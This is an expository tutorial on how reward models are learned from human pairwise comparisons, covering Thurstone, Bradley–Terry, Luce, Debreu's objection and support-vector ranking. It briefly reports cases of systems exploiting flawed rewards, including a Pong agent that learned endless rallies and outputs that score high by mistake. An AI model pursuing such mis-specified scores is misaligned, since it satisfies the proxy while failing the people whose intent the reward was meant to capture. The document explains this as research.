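# Learning human preferences from comparisons: pairwise models, ordinal regression and reward models

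## From a person's choice to a reward

Learning from comparisons is a way of teaching a machine what people want: engineers show people two of its outputs and ask which is better. The people who answer are *raters*. From many such answers engineers train a *reward model*, a program that takes any output, whether a paragraph of text or a stretch of robot movement, and returns a single number, its *score*. The score should come out higher for outputs that raters would prefer, and it then serves as the training signal for a second system. Many of the leading language models have gone through a stage of this kind. The whole procedure goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error: a system tries something, receives a number for it, the *reward*, and shifts towards whatever earned more.)

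The method exists because, for many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chat assistant, and asks which is better. Unlike "Who is the president?", that question has no single correct answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. An engineer would have to define a good scramble in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the person wanted. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now train directly against that check, without a rater. Lambert treats this as a separate stage of training a language model, and says comparisons mainly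 help with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

### Why two outputs and not a mark out of ten

Raters can compare two outputs without a shared scale. When they score one output at a time instead, one rater's seven may be another's five, and what a rater means by seven can change over an afternoon.

Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently, especially when judging simulated robots. They gave no figures for this observation, but they did measure a different advantage. They replaced the human with a simulated judge that made comparisons using the true reward, and trained the reward model either on those comparisons or on the true reward totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict.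 On Atari video games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. So part of the benefit of comparisons doesn't come from human psychology, and that part depends on the task.

Evidence about people comes from other fields. In document retrieval, *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which assessors agree more when they choose which of two documents is more relevant to a query than when they grade each document alone. In food science, the argument is partly about taste fatigue. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, notes that tasters judge more easily when they have only a few samples at a time.

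Judging is also easier than doing. Most people could not steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but they can tell which of two clips looks more like one. Lambert makes the same point about text, where telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing the good one.

The drawback of a comparison is that it does not show how much better the winner was, or whether either output was good. Raters who compare two wrong answers will still pick one, and Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often only the less bad of the two.

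*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual record of a comparison for a language model as a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Christiano and colleagues stored two clips of one to two seconds each, with a label for which clip the rater preferred or whether the two were tied. They left out pairs that the rater could not compare. Their contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair. These records don't include whether the rater was sure, in a hurry, or following an instruction she thought was silly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against treating the labels like the answers in a mathematics dataset, since two reasonable raters may disagree and a rater may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

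### Scores, probabilities and likelihood

Suppose a rater compares three summaries of the same news article, A, B and C. A model assigns each summary an unobserved score to explain the rater's choices. Say the scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. In the usual model, only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to all three would not change any prediction.

A gap is usually converted into a prediction with the *logistic function*, 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), an S-shaped curve that always lies between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99 per cent. So the model predicts that the rater will choose A over B about 73 times in a hundred, and A over C about 88 times. This rule, in which the chance of a preference is the logistic function of the difference in scores, is the Bradley–Terry model, which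 the next section examines.

*Likelihood* measures how well a set of scores fits the rater's answers. It is the probability that the model gives to those answers under those scores. Suppose the rater chose A over B, B over C, and A over C. If the answers are independent, the likelihood under the scores above is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88, or about 0.47. With all three scores equal, it would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, and with the scores reversed it would fall below 0.01. Fitting a model means searching for the scores that maximize the likelihood.

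Those three answers satisfy *transitivity*, which means that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the third answer is instead C over A, the answers form a *cycle*, and no ranking agrees with all of them. The model then fits the answers best when all three summaries have the same score, which gives a likelihood of 0.125, so a rater with three definite opinions can end up with the same scores as one who tossed a coin for each answer.

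In the example, each summary has its own score, and a fourth summary would have none until somebody compared it with another. A reward model instead computes the score from the output itself, so it can score text that no rater has seen. In current practice, it is usually a language model with a small extra component that converts the model's internal representation of the text into one number.

### What happens to the score

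That ability makes the method practical. Reinforcement learning may need many thousands of judgements, far more than people can supply, so the reward model supplies them instead. Lambert describes the basic recipe for a language model in three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons of its responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use the reward model to score the language model's responses to new prompts, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Christiano and colleagues, who kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained, needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of its interactions with its environment. The backflip took 900 comparisons and under an hour of a person's time.

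### Where the method came from

The idea of deriving a scale from comparisons is about ninety years older than that backflip. It began in psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to their physical causes. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that the same observer, given the same pair of weights twice, may answer differently. He used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the two weights lie on the observer's inner scale. If the observer finds one weight heavier 99 times in a hundred, they lie far apart, and if it is 55 times, they lie close together. The calculation didn't require physical weights, so it worked equally for the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and did not think it was a real quantity in the head. Later, in *The Measurement of Value*,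 he described its unit as "frankly subjective" but added that the method still allowed formal checks of internal consistency.

According to Bradley, Ernst Zermelo seems to have been the first to propose what is now called the Bradley–Terry model, in 1929, for chess competitions. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it in 1952 for experiments where no natural measuring scale exists, especially those on taste. The model's scores can be used to predict comparisons that nobody has made, as one of Bradley's examples shows. Tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, but never compared the third with the fourth. Because they had compared both with the other two, the fitted scores still give an estimate that the third would beat the fourth about 62 per cent of the time.

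Others kept arriving at the same formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the more notable motivations for it, including an argument that it is the simplest suitable model under plausible constraints. This convergence is a good reason to try the model first, but it isn't evidence that people choose the way the model assumes.

Around 2000, machine learning researchers began using comparisons to rank documents for search engines. The score had to be a function of the document and the query, because new searches would bring up documents that nobody had compared. Such a function is already most of a reward model, and reinforcement learning added a second system to train on the score. From about 2011, researchers learned rewards from people's ratings and rankings, mostly on small problems or with hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues scaled the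 approach up to neural networks in 2017, and researchers began applying it to language models in 2019.

As these methods developed, what people were asked to judge became much vaguer. Thurstone insisted that an experiment begin by specifying the attribute, such as weight or excellence of handwriting, whereas a rater of chat responses judges something closer to "better, all things considered". *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes assumptions behind this practice, including that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values and that one model can represent many users by aggregating their preferences. Neither assumption comes from Thurstone or from Bradley and Terry.

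### Four views of one answer

The rater's choice of summary A over summary B can be interpreted in four ways, which lead to different methods.

In models that follow Thurstone, a rater's choice between A and B is a noisy measurement of their hidden scores. If she picks A, then A probably scores higher, but she might pick B tomorrow. How often she does so helps indicate the size of the gap between the scores.

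One can also treat the answer as a constraint that A's score must exceed B's by at least a fixed margin. The fitting procedure then searches for scores that keep violations as few and as small as possible. This approach does not model how often a rater would change her mind. Support-vector ranking, a method from earlier work on document ranking, works this way.

"A over B" may also leave out whether the rater found A slightly or vastly better, which a scale of five or eight steps could have recorded. Ordinal regression predicts such ordered categories by dividing a continuous score at thresholds learned from the data. Developers have often collected these graded comparisons and then discarded the grades. Lambert reports that Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale and reduced the answers to better or worse before training.

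On the last view, a hidden score need not exist. Imagine a rater who picks the more accurate of two summaries when they differ a lot in accuracy, and otherwise picks the shorter one. Let A be the most accurate and the longest, C the least accurate and the shortest, and B in between on both counts. If only A and C differ a lot in accuracy, she prefers B to A and C to B because they are shorter, but A to C because it is more accurate. She has applied her rule correctly, so she will repeat this cycle every time she compares them.

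The views differ on three questions. One is whether a single rater answers consistently. Asking her again and averaging her answers will gradually remove contradictions that are noise, but those that come from a rule like the one above will recur.

When raters disagree with each other, pooling their choices can hide the disagreement. In an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two judges compared pork roasts from hogs on three diets, and each judge tried every pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in one of ten tastings, the other in seven of ten. Pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, so a single set of scores for both judges suggests that diet hardly mattered, which is wrong for at least the first judge. Fifteen answers from each judge are too few to draw conclusions about pork, but the problem is general. Thurstone thought it safe to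 treat a group as one observer provided that prejudices for or against particular features did not split it. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) similarly notes that one reward model cannot always faithfully summarise preferences that vary from rater to rater.

When the assumptions behind a preference model fail, its scores may still be good enough for a market researcher, who only needs them to be roughly right for the products being compared. Errors matter more in a reward model, because the system trained on it moves towards whatever scores highest, including outputs that score high by mistake. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they trained a reward model only on comparisons from the start of a training run on the video game Pong. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The cause was outdated comparisons,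 not inconsistent raters.

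## A comparison as a noisy reading of a hidden score

On the probabilistic view, a rater's changes of mind give information about the gap between two scores, and one score per summary can account for many answers at once. Ten summaries make 45 pairs. Since only differences between scores matter, the model has nine free parameters to match the preference rates on all 45 pairs, so it could be wrong in 36 independent ways. The best argument for the model is that it makes many predictions that anyone with enough comparisons can check.

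### Thurstone's normal errors

In Thurstone's model, each item makes an impression on the rater, and the impression varies from one occasion to the next. A's impression is s_A + ε_A, where s_A is its score and ε_A is a random error with a normal distribution (the bell curve) and an average of zero. The rater picks the item that makes the larger impression, so she picks A over B whenever ε_B − ε_A is smaller than s_A − s_B.

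The difference between two such errors is also normal. Its standard deviation is √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B), where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two errors and r is the correlation between them. Dividing A's score minus B's by this number gives z, and the chance that she picks A is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. An experimenter works backwards, using the share of choices that went to A to find z, and then z to find the gap in scores.

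The full formula cannot be solved if every pair may have its own correlation, because each new pair adds one unknown along with one observation. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with successively stronger assumptions. Even with a single correlation for the whole series, the experimenter needs at least five items, which supply ten proportions for nine unknowns. Case V, the simplest, assumes that all errors have the same spread and are uncorrelated. The gap is then √2 times z, measured in standard deviations of the error. If a rater picks A over B two times in three, z is 0.43 and the gap is 0.61. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling and warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test. Case V is the version that corresponds to the Bradley–Terry model.

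Thurstone defined the scale's spacing so that a single observer's impressions would follow a normal curve. He also suggested trying other shapes, including a triangular one. He thought an experiment showing that the normal curve left the smallest discrepancies would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery so far in psychological measurement.

### Gumbel errors and the Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model follows from the same set-up if the errors have a Gumbel distribution instead. This distribution is a lopsided bell with a long right tail, and the chance that an error falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). It describes the largest of many random quantities, much as the normal curve describes their average. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* recounts a psychological interpretation that Thompson and Singh gave in 1967, in which a sensation results from many small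 stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, Thurstone's model follows, and if it is the strongest of them, the Bradley–Terry model follows.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let π_A = e^(s_A) and π_B = e^(s_B), and call these the *strengths* of the two items.

- If A's impression happens to be x, the chance that B's is smaller is exp(−π_B e^(−x)).
- The probability density of A's impression at x is π_A e^(−x) exp(−π_A e^(−x)).
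- Multiply the two, add up over all values of x, and substitute t = e^(−x). This leaves the integral of π_A exp(−(π_A + π_B)t) for t from zero to infinity, which equals π_A/(π_A + π_B).

Dividing top and bottom by π_A turns this into 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))), the logistic function of the gap in scores. Thurstone's model instead uses the normal cumulative distribution function to turn the gap into a probability. Statisticians call the inverse of such a function, which turns a probability back into a gap, the *link function*.

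The last integral also solves an easier problem, in which each item has an alarm clock that rings at a random time, at an average rate equal to the item's strength, and the first clock to ring wins. With strengths of 4 and 2, A's clock rings first two times in three.

Good pairwise predictions would not confirm that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other, admittedly odd, error distributions give exactly the same predictions for pairs. The Gumbel becomes the only possibility once people also choose among three items at a time.

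### Luce's route without noise

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the Bradley–Terry formula without assuming any errors. He started from his *choice axiom*, which is a condition on observable choices. Suppose a rater sees three summaries together and picks A with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. If C is removed, the axiom requires the probabilities of A and B to stay in the same proportion, so the chance of A becomes 4/7 divided by 6/7, which is 2/3. In general, the probability of choosing an item from a smaller set equals its probability in the full set divided by the total probability of the items that remain. For any pair, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each item's probability in the full set as its strength.

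Luce's reason was that people often narrow a choice down in stages. He granted that the stages may affect the outcome of a complicated choice, but argued that they should not affect the outcome of a simple one.

I. J. Good had used a related condition in 1955, that odds multiply. If the odds of A over B are 2 to 1 and those of B over C are 2 to 1, the odds of A over C must be 4 to 1. Equivalently, a cycle must be as probable in one direction as in the other. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the chance of A over B, B over C and C over A is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or 4/45. The chance of the opposite cycle is 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5, which is also 4/45. So a rater who fits the model and answers each of the three questions once will produce a cycle about 18 per cent of the time. One cycle is weak evidence against a hidden score, but a surplus of cycles in one direction over many repetitions would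 be much better evidence.

There are many such derivations, but they are not independent of one another. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* acknowledges that several of the axioms could be seen as restatements of the same idea.

### Fitting the scores to 34 comparisons

Suppose raters make 34 pairwise comparisons among the three summaries. A beats B in 8 of 12 comparisons, B beats C in 8 of 12, and A beats C in 8 of 10. The observed odds are 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, so strengths of 4, 2 and 1 match all three exactly. The scores are the natural logarithms of the strengths: 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Real data would almost never fit exactly, so one has to search for the scores with the greatest likelihood.

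Zermelo already had a method for this, which starts from any strengths and updates them repeatedly. In each round, an item's new strength is its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents, in which each term is the number of comparisons with that opponent divided by the sum of the two current strengths. Here A has 16 wins, B has 12 and C has 6. Starting from equal strengths, the first round gives a ratio of 2.67 : 1.83 : 1, the second 3.44 : 2.02 : 1 and the third 3.73 : 2.02 : 1, and further rounds converge to 4 : 2 : 1. The data are about 27 times as likely under these strengths as under equal ones.

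At the maximum, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The fitted model expects A to win 8 of its 12 comparisons with B and 8 of its 10 with C, for a total of 16, which is the number A won. Once the list of pairs is fixed, the fit depends only on the win totals. An item that beats the strongest opponent and loses to the weakest gets the same score as one that does the reverse, if both faced the same opponents equally often. Bühlmann and Huber proved the converse in 1963, showing that the win totals are enough only if the model is Bradley–Terry. Whether this property is desirable depends on the use. Most people would say that a chess player who beats the champion and loses to a beginner has shown something unusual, but the player's score is the same as if those two results were reversed.

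Indirect comparisons also make the estimates more precise. With only the ten direct comparisons, the estimated gap of 1.39 between A and C would have a standard error of 0.79. Adding the 24 comparisons that involve B reduces it to 0.58. The uncertainty is still large, with a 95 per cent interval of about 56 to 93 per cent for the chance that A beats C.

The choice of curve can make little difference to the predictions. Suppose we know only that A beats B two times in three and that B beats C two times in three. Bradley–Terry then predicts that A will beat C with probability 0.8000. Thurstone's curve gives 0.8055, because z is 0.4307 for each step and 0.8615 for both together. Even if we knew the first two rates exactly, we would need around 20,000 comparisons of A with C before the difference reached two standard errors.

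A third model, which Dawkins published in 1969, illustrates the same point. Every option has a threshold, and the person's level of excitation goes up and down. If the excitation passes only one of the two thresholds, she chooses that option, and if it passes both, she picks at random. This gives 0.778 for the same problem. Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's large collection of pairwise data very well.

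The curves differ noticeably when one item is much better than the other. If A beats B nine times in ten, and B beats C nine times in ten, then C should beat A in 0.5 per cent of comparisons on Thurstone's curve, 1.2 per cent on the logistic and 2 per cent in Dawkins's model. Someone who mostly compares items of similar quality can ignore the choice of curve. The choice matters more when a rater picks an item that looks far worse than its rival, because an answer that Thurstone's curve predicts once in 200 comparisons and Dawkins's model predicts once in 50 will shift the fitted scores by different amounts.

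### What comparisons leave undetermined

Predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so comparisons do not fix the zero point. Equivalently, multiplying all the strengths by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. One common convention, used in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), is to make the strengths add up to 1, which here would give 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Another is to set one item's score to zero, as with C above, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a summary is worthless.

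The unit of the score is also a convention. Gaps are measured in units of noise, so raters who answer less consistently produce smaller gaps between the same items. If one team of raters gives a gap of 2 and another gives a gap of 1, the second team may care less about the difference or may have been more careless, and we can't tell which from the comparisons alone.

There may also be no finite set of scores that maximizes the likelihood. In the previous section, a rater chose A over B, B over C and A over C, once each, and scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave her answers a likelihood of 0.47. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 would give 0.76. Because A never lost and C never won, spreading the scores further apart keeps raising the likelihood toward 1, but it never reaches 1.

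L. R. Ford gave the general condition in 1957. However one divides the items into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first. Equivalently, if one draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, it must be possible to travel from any item to any other along the arrows. The condition fails if nobody compared two groups with each other, which leaves the gap between them undetermined, or if one group won every time, which makes the gap infinite. Adding a penalty for large scores gives a finite answer, but the size of the gap then depends partly on the size of the penalty.

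A chatbot leaderboard can easily meet the condition. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite one with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. For N items paired at random, they give a theoretical minimum on the order of N log N comparisons. The data used to train a reward model fall far short of this. Each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons, and each pair is unconnected to the others and has an undefeated winner. Separate scores for each response could not be estimated from such data, and the method works only because a reward model computes the score from features that responses share.

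### From pairs to whole rankings

Raters sometimes put several items in order. The alarm clocks can model this too if we let them all run and rank the items in the order in which they ring. A's clock rings first with probability 4/7, and B's then rings before C's with probability 2/3. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 8/21, or about 38 per cent, and the exact reverse has probability 1/21. This is the *Plackett–Luce model*. In Luce's terms, the rater picks the best item, then the best of what remains, and so on. Goodman and Nguyen note that Luce's choice axiom and Luce's *ranking postulate* together yield this family of models, and they derive the axiom itself from a further condition.

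Unlike the pairwise model, the extension assumes that a rater ranks items from the top down. She could instead start at the bottom, setting aside the worst item and then the next worst, with probabilities inversely proportional to the items' strengths. Her choices between any two items would still follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same strengths, 4 : 2 : 1, so no amount of data on pairs would show which way she works. But the ranking A, C, B would have a probability of 8/35 (23 per cent), compared with 4/21 (19 per cent) for a rater who starts at the top.

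### What the model requires of raters

The textbook version of the model holds for a rater, or for a group of raters that the model treats as one, under five conditions:

- Each item has one score, which stays the same on every occasion and against every opponent.
- Errors are independent, both between the two items in a comparison and from one comparison to the next.
- The noise is equally large on every pair.
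- Preferences satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. If the rater picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then she picks A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates.
- The odds of A against B do not depend on what else is on offer. This is *independence from irrelevant alternatives*.

The basic model also has no place for ties, although statisticians have added one, as they have for answers such as "slightly better".

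Representing something as complicated as a piece of writing by a single score is already a strong assumption. Thurstone (1929), in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, pointed out that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object, and that counting a table's legs does not completely describe the table. A rater who weighs accuracy against brevity can still satisfy the assumption, but only if she combines them into one score in the same way every time.

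The errors for the two items in a comparison can be positively or negatively correlated. Thurstone noticed that a judge in a generous mood will think better of both specimens of handwriting, which makes the errors rise together. With weights or shades of grey, contrast has the reverse effect. For example, one weight seems heavier because the other seems light. Correlation causes problems when it differs between pairs. If it is the same for every pair, it does no harm, and Yellott showed that in Case V it only changes the unit of the scale.

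Whether repeated comparisons are independent depends on where the noise comes from. Thurstone began with a single observer whose impressions fluctuate, then extended his law of comparative judgment to groups. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applied Case V of the law to a group in which each person judged each pair once. In the group version that Sun and colleagues describe for reward models, each response has a true utility, each rater adds a personal bias, and she then answers without any randomness, so the noise is the variation in bias across raters. Both accounts lead to the same formula, but they differ in what happens when the same rater sees the same pair again. If her impressions fluctuate, she may change her answer, so asking again yields new information. If the noise comes only from differences between raters, she repeats her answer, and ten answers from her about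 that pair are no more informative than one. A dataset in which a few raters supply most of the comparisons can therefore look far more informative than it is.

When noise is unequal, a Case V analysis places items that are hard to judge too close to their rivals. Suppose two summaries lie one unit apart on Thurstone's scale. If both errors have a standard deviation of 1, raters choose the better summary 76 per cent of the time. If one summary is hard to judge and its error has a standard deviation of 3, they choose the better one only 62 per cent of the time, and the analysis estimates the gap as 0.45 instead of 1. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gives a criterion for deciding whether a set of data needs unequal spreads.

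Transitivity for probabilities can be weak, moderate or strong. Suppose again that A beats B at least half the time and that B beats C at least half the time. *Weak* stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. The *moderate* version requires A's win rate over C to be at least the smaller of the other two win rates, and the *strong* version requires it to be at least the larger. Bradley–Terry satisfies all three, as does any model in which the chance of a preference rises with the gap in scores and depends on nothing else, because the gap from A to C is the sum of the other two gaps and so is at least as large as either.

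Thurstone's full law, which allows unequal spreads and correlations, can violate the strong version but always satisfies the moderate one. The z for A and C is the sum of the gaps for A and B and for B and C, divided by a spread that can't exceed the sum of those two pairs' spreads, so it is at least as large as the smaller of their z values. If people violate only the strong version, one can keep the hidden score and change the noise, but if they violate weak transitivity, no score gets even the direction of every preference right. A later section covers experiments on how people actually behave.

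### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu criticized independence from irrelevant alternatives in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used three gramophone records. One is of a Debussy quartet, and the other two are of the same Beethoven symphony, played by the same orchestra under different conductors. A listener picks the Debussy over either Beethoven three times in five, and is indifferent between the two Beethovens. What will he do when he can choose from all three?

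Suppose a listener picks a Debussy record over either of two Beethoven records with probability 3/5, and picks between the two Beethovens with equal probability. The strengths must then be in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2, so under Luce's axiom he picks the Debussy with probability 3/7 when offered all three. Adding the second Beethoven record therefore makes him more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy, although it adds almost nothing to his options. Intuitively, the probability of choosing the Debussy should stay near 3/5, with the two Beethovens sharing the rest.

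Yellott's analysis shows that the fault disappears when every option is duplicated the same number of times. If someone can choose coffee, tea or milk, replacing each cup with the same number of identical cups should not change the chance that they choose coffee. Luce's axiom satisfies this condition, and among models with independent errors only the Gumbel version does. It works because the largest of several Gumbel errors has the same distribution as one of them, shifted upwards, and the shift is equal for all three drinks. In Debreu's example, the model fails because only one option has a duplicate. Beethoven gets two independent draws and Debussy gets one, although the listener's feelings about the two Beethoven records are hardly independent.

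One reply is to put similar items into groups, or *nests*. In a nested model, the listener in effect chooses between composers and then between conductors. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how distinct the items within a nest are. The Beethoven nest has 2^λ times the strength of a single Beethoven record, so the chance of choosing the Debussy is 1.5/(1.5 + 2^λ). This is Luce's 3/7 when λ = 1 and 51 per cent when λ = 0.5, and it approaches 3/5 as λ approaches 0. The choices between any two of the records stay as Debreu described them.

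The other reply is to let the errors of similar items rise and fall together. Thurstone's 1927 law already allowed this through the correlation r, which he dropped only when he simplified the law. Debreu's objection therefore applies to Luce's axiom and to independent Gumbel or normal errors, but not to hidden scores in general. According to Decision Science News, Luce offered the axiom as an elegantly simple theory with many surprising consequences, not as the correct one, so that a failure would show which part needed more work. Later theorists added similarity and context.

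Similarity between items causes trouble even when raters only ever see two at a time. Pairwise comparison does stop two copies of a response from splitting the vote, since they never appear together with a rival, and the Debussy beats each Beethoven by the same margin as before. But raters might compare a summary A, a second version A+ with one spelling mistake corrected, and a quite different summary B. They will prefer A+ to A almost every time, say 99 times in a hundred. If they are evenly split between A and B, strong stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A+ over B at least 99 times in a hundred. That is an implausibly large effect for one spelling correction, and 53 times in a hundred would be more believable.

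Thurstone's model can represent this case by letting errors be correlated. Suppose A and B have equal scores and A+ is 0.1 higher, with errors of standard deviation 1. The errors for A and A+ have a correlation of 0.999, because a rater will judge the two versions almost alike, while B's error is independent of both. A rater then chooses A+ over A about 99 per cent of the time, but A+ over B only 53 per cent of the time. Bradley–Terry has no parameter for this correlation. Fitted to 100 comparisons of each pair at these rates, it gives A+ about a 70 per cent chance of beating B, and B about a 67 per cent chance of beating A, although raters were evenly split between A and B.

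Both remedies require additional data. Someone has to decide which items belong together, or estimate the correlations from repeated comparisons of the same and related pairs, but a typical reward-model dataset contains each response only once.

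## A comparison as an order constraint: support-vector ranking

A search engine has to put pages in order, and the order is the same whether 60% or 90% of users would prefer the first page to the second. Researchers who treat comparisons as order constraints therefore leave out the noise model, so they don't have to choose between normal and Gumbel errors. Their scores rank the pages but don't give the probability that a user would prefer one page to another, which matters only if the application needs that probability.

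### From ranked documents to classified pairs

*Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer, 1999) starts with items that somebody has already sorted into ranks, such as documents marked relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant to a query. A *feature vector*, which is a list of numbers such as how often each word occurs, describes each document. The aim is to find a function of these numbers that puts new documents in the right order. The function's error is the share of pairs that it puts in the wrong order.

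They first form every pair of documents with different ranks. Six documents, two in each of three ranks, give 12 such pairs, which leaves out the three pairs of equal rank. Each pair gets a label z, which is +1 if the first document is better and −1 if the second is. A ranking orders a pair wrongly exactly when it predicts the wrong label, so ranking becomes a two-class classification problem, for which good methods already existed.

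Next they assume that the score is a weighted sum of the features, w·x, where w contains one weight for each feature. A pair (x1, x2) is in the right order if z·w(x1 − x2) is positive. Only the difference between the two vectors matters, so a single point can represent a pair of documents.

They then ask for slightly more than the right order:

z·w(x1 − x2) ≥ 1 − ξ

The 1 is the required lead of the better document. The nonnegative *slack* ξ is the amount by which a pair falls short of that lead. A slack between 0 and 1 means that the order is right but the lead is too small, and a slack above 1 means that the order is wrong. The method picks the weights w that minimize the squared length of w plus C times the total slack. The user chooses the constant C, which determines how heavily violations count. This is the *support-vector machine*, a standard classification method, applied to differences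 between items.

### A worked example

Suppose a rater compares news summaries described by two features, accuracy and brevity. In the first comparison, she prefers a summary that is 2 points more accurate and 1 point less brief, so the difference is (2, −1). In the second, the summaries are equally accurate and she prefers the one that is 2 points briefer, so the difference is (0, 2). Without slack, the constraints are 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1. By the second constraint, the brevity weight must be at least 0.5, and by the first, the accuracy weight must then be at least 0.75. The smallest weights are therefore (0.75, 0.5), and with them each preferred summary scores exactly 1 higher than the alternative.

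Weights of (3, 0.5) would also satisfy both constraints, with leads of 5.5 and 1, but smaller weights keep the nearest point farther from the boundary between the two classes. A point's distance from the boundary equals its lead divided by the length of w. With (0.75, 0.5), whose length is 0.90, both points lie 1.11 from the boundary. With (3, 0.5), whose length is 3.04, the second point lies only 0.33 away, so a small change in the features could reverse the order. The distance to the nearest point is the *margin*, and minimizing the length of w maximizes it.

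Herbrich and colleagues support this choice with a theorem showing that a wider margin lowers the upper limit on the share of new pairs that the score will misorder. The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, but it assumes that the items are independent draws from one population and that the score orders every training pair correctly. It therefore does not cover data in which raters contradict themselves.

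Slack allows the method to handle contradictory answers. Suppose the rater sees the first pair again and picks the other summary, which adds the difference (−2, 1). No weights can satisfy both answers. Set C = 1 and use half the squared length of w in the objective, as later versions of the method do. If the weights stay at (0.75, 0.5), the new answer has a lead of −1 and a slack of 2. With weights of (0, 0.5), the two conflicting answers have leads of −0.5 and 0.5, and their slacks of 1.5 and 0.5 also add up to 2. The total slack is the same and the weights are shorter, so the solution is (0, 0.5), the same as from the brevity comparison alone.

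The two conflicting answers have cancelled out, and the briefer summary of the disputed pair now has the higher score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same split would be evidence that the two summaries are about equally good, and would pull their scores together. When comparisons are treated as order constraints, one answer each way provides no evidence about the scores as long as the lead stays between −1 and 1.

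If the rater sees the pair a third time and returns to her first choice, the weights go back to (0.75, 0.5). They would be the same if she had made that choice 99 times out of 100, because they depend only on which summary she chose more often.

### Curved scores

A weighted sum can't express some preferences, such as a rater valuing brevity only in accurate summaries. The support-vector machine can handle such preferences because the best weights are always a combination of the training differences. In the example without contradictions, (0.75, 0.5) equals 0.375 × (2, −1) + 0.4375 × (0, 2). Pairs whose lead is larger than 1 are left out of this combination, and the remaining pairs are the *support vectors*.

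To score a new item, a program only needs its inner products with training items, each computed by multiplying matching features and adding the results. It can replace each inner product with a *kernel*, another function of the two items. Herbrich and colleagues used the kernel (x·x′ + 1)², which gives the same result as an inner product of longer vectors that also contain the squares and products of the original features. The score can then depend on accuracy times brevity without anyone adding that product as a feature.

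### What the 1999 experiments found

In the first experiment, Herbrich and colleagues drew 1,000 random points in a square, gave each a hidden score of 10(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) plus normal noise, and divided the scores into five ranks at unequal intervals. They trained on between 5 and 45 points, repeated this 100 times for each training set size, and counted misordered pairs among the remaining points. They compared their method with a support-vector classifier, which treated the five ranks as unrelated categories, and with support-vector regression, which treated them as the numbers 1 to 5.

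The ranking method improved much faster than the classifier as the training set grew, which is unsurprising because the classifier ignored that rank 3 lies between ranks 2 and 4. The comparison with regression is more informative because regression assumes equal spacing between ranks, which the order view does not. The abstract claims that the new method beat regression, but the text describes the two learning curves as very close and attributes this to the settings chosen for regression, which ignored errors of up to half a rank. On this evidence, treating ranks as evenly spaced numbers did little harm, even though the true spacing was uneven. The data came from a hidden score with normally distributed errors, much as in Thurstone's model, so the experiment did not test the method on other kinds of noise.

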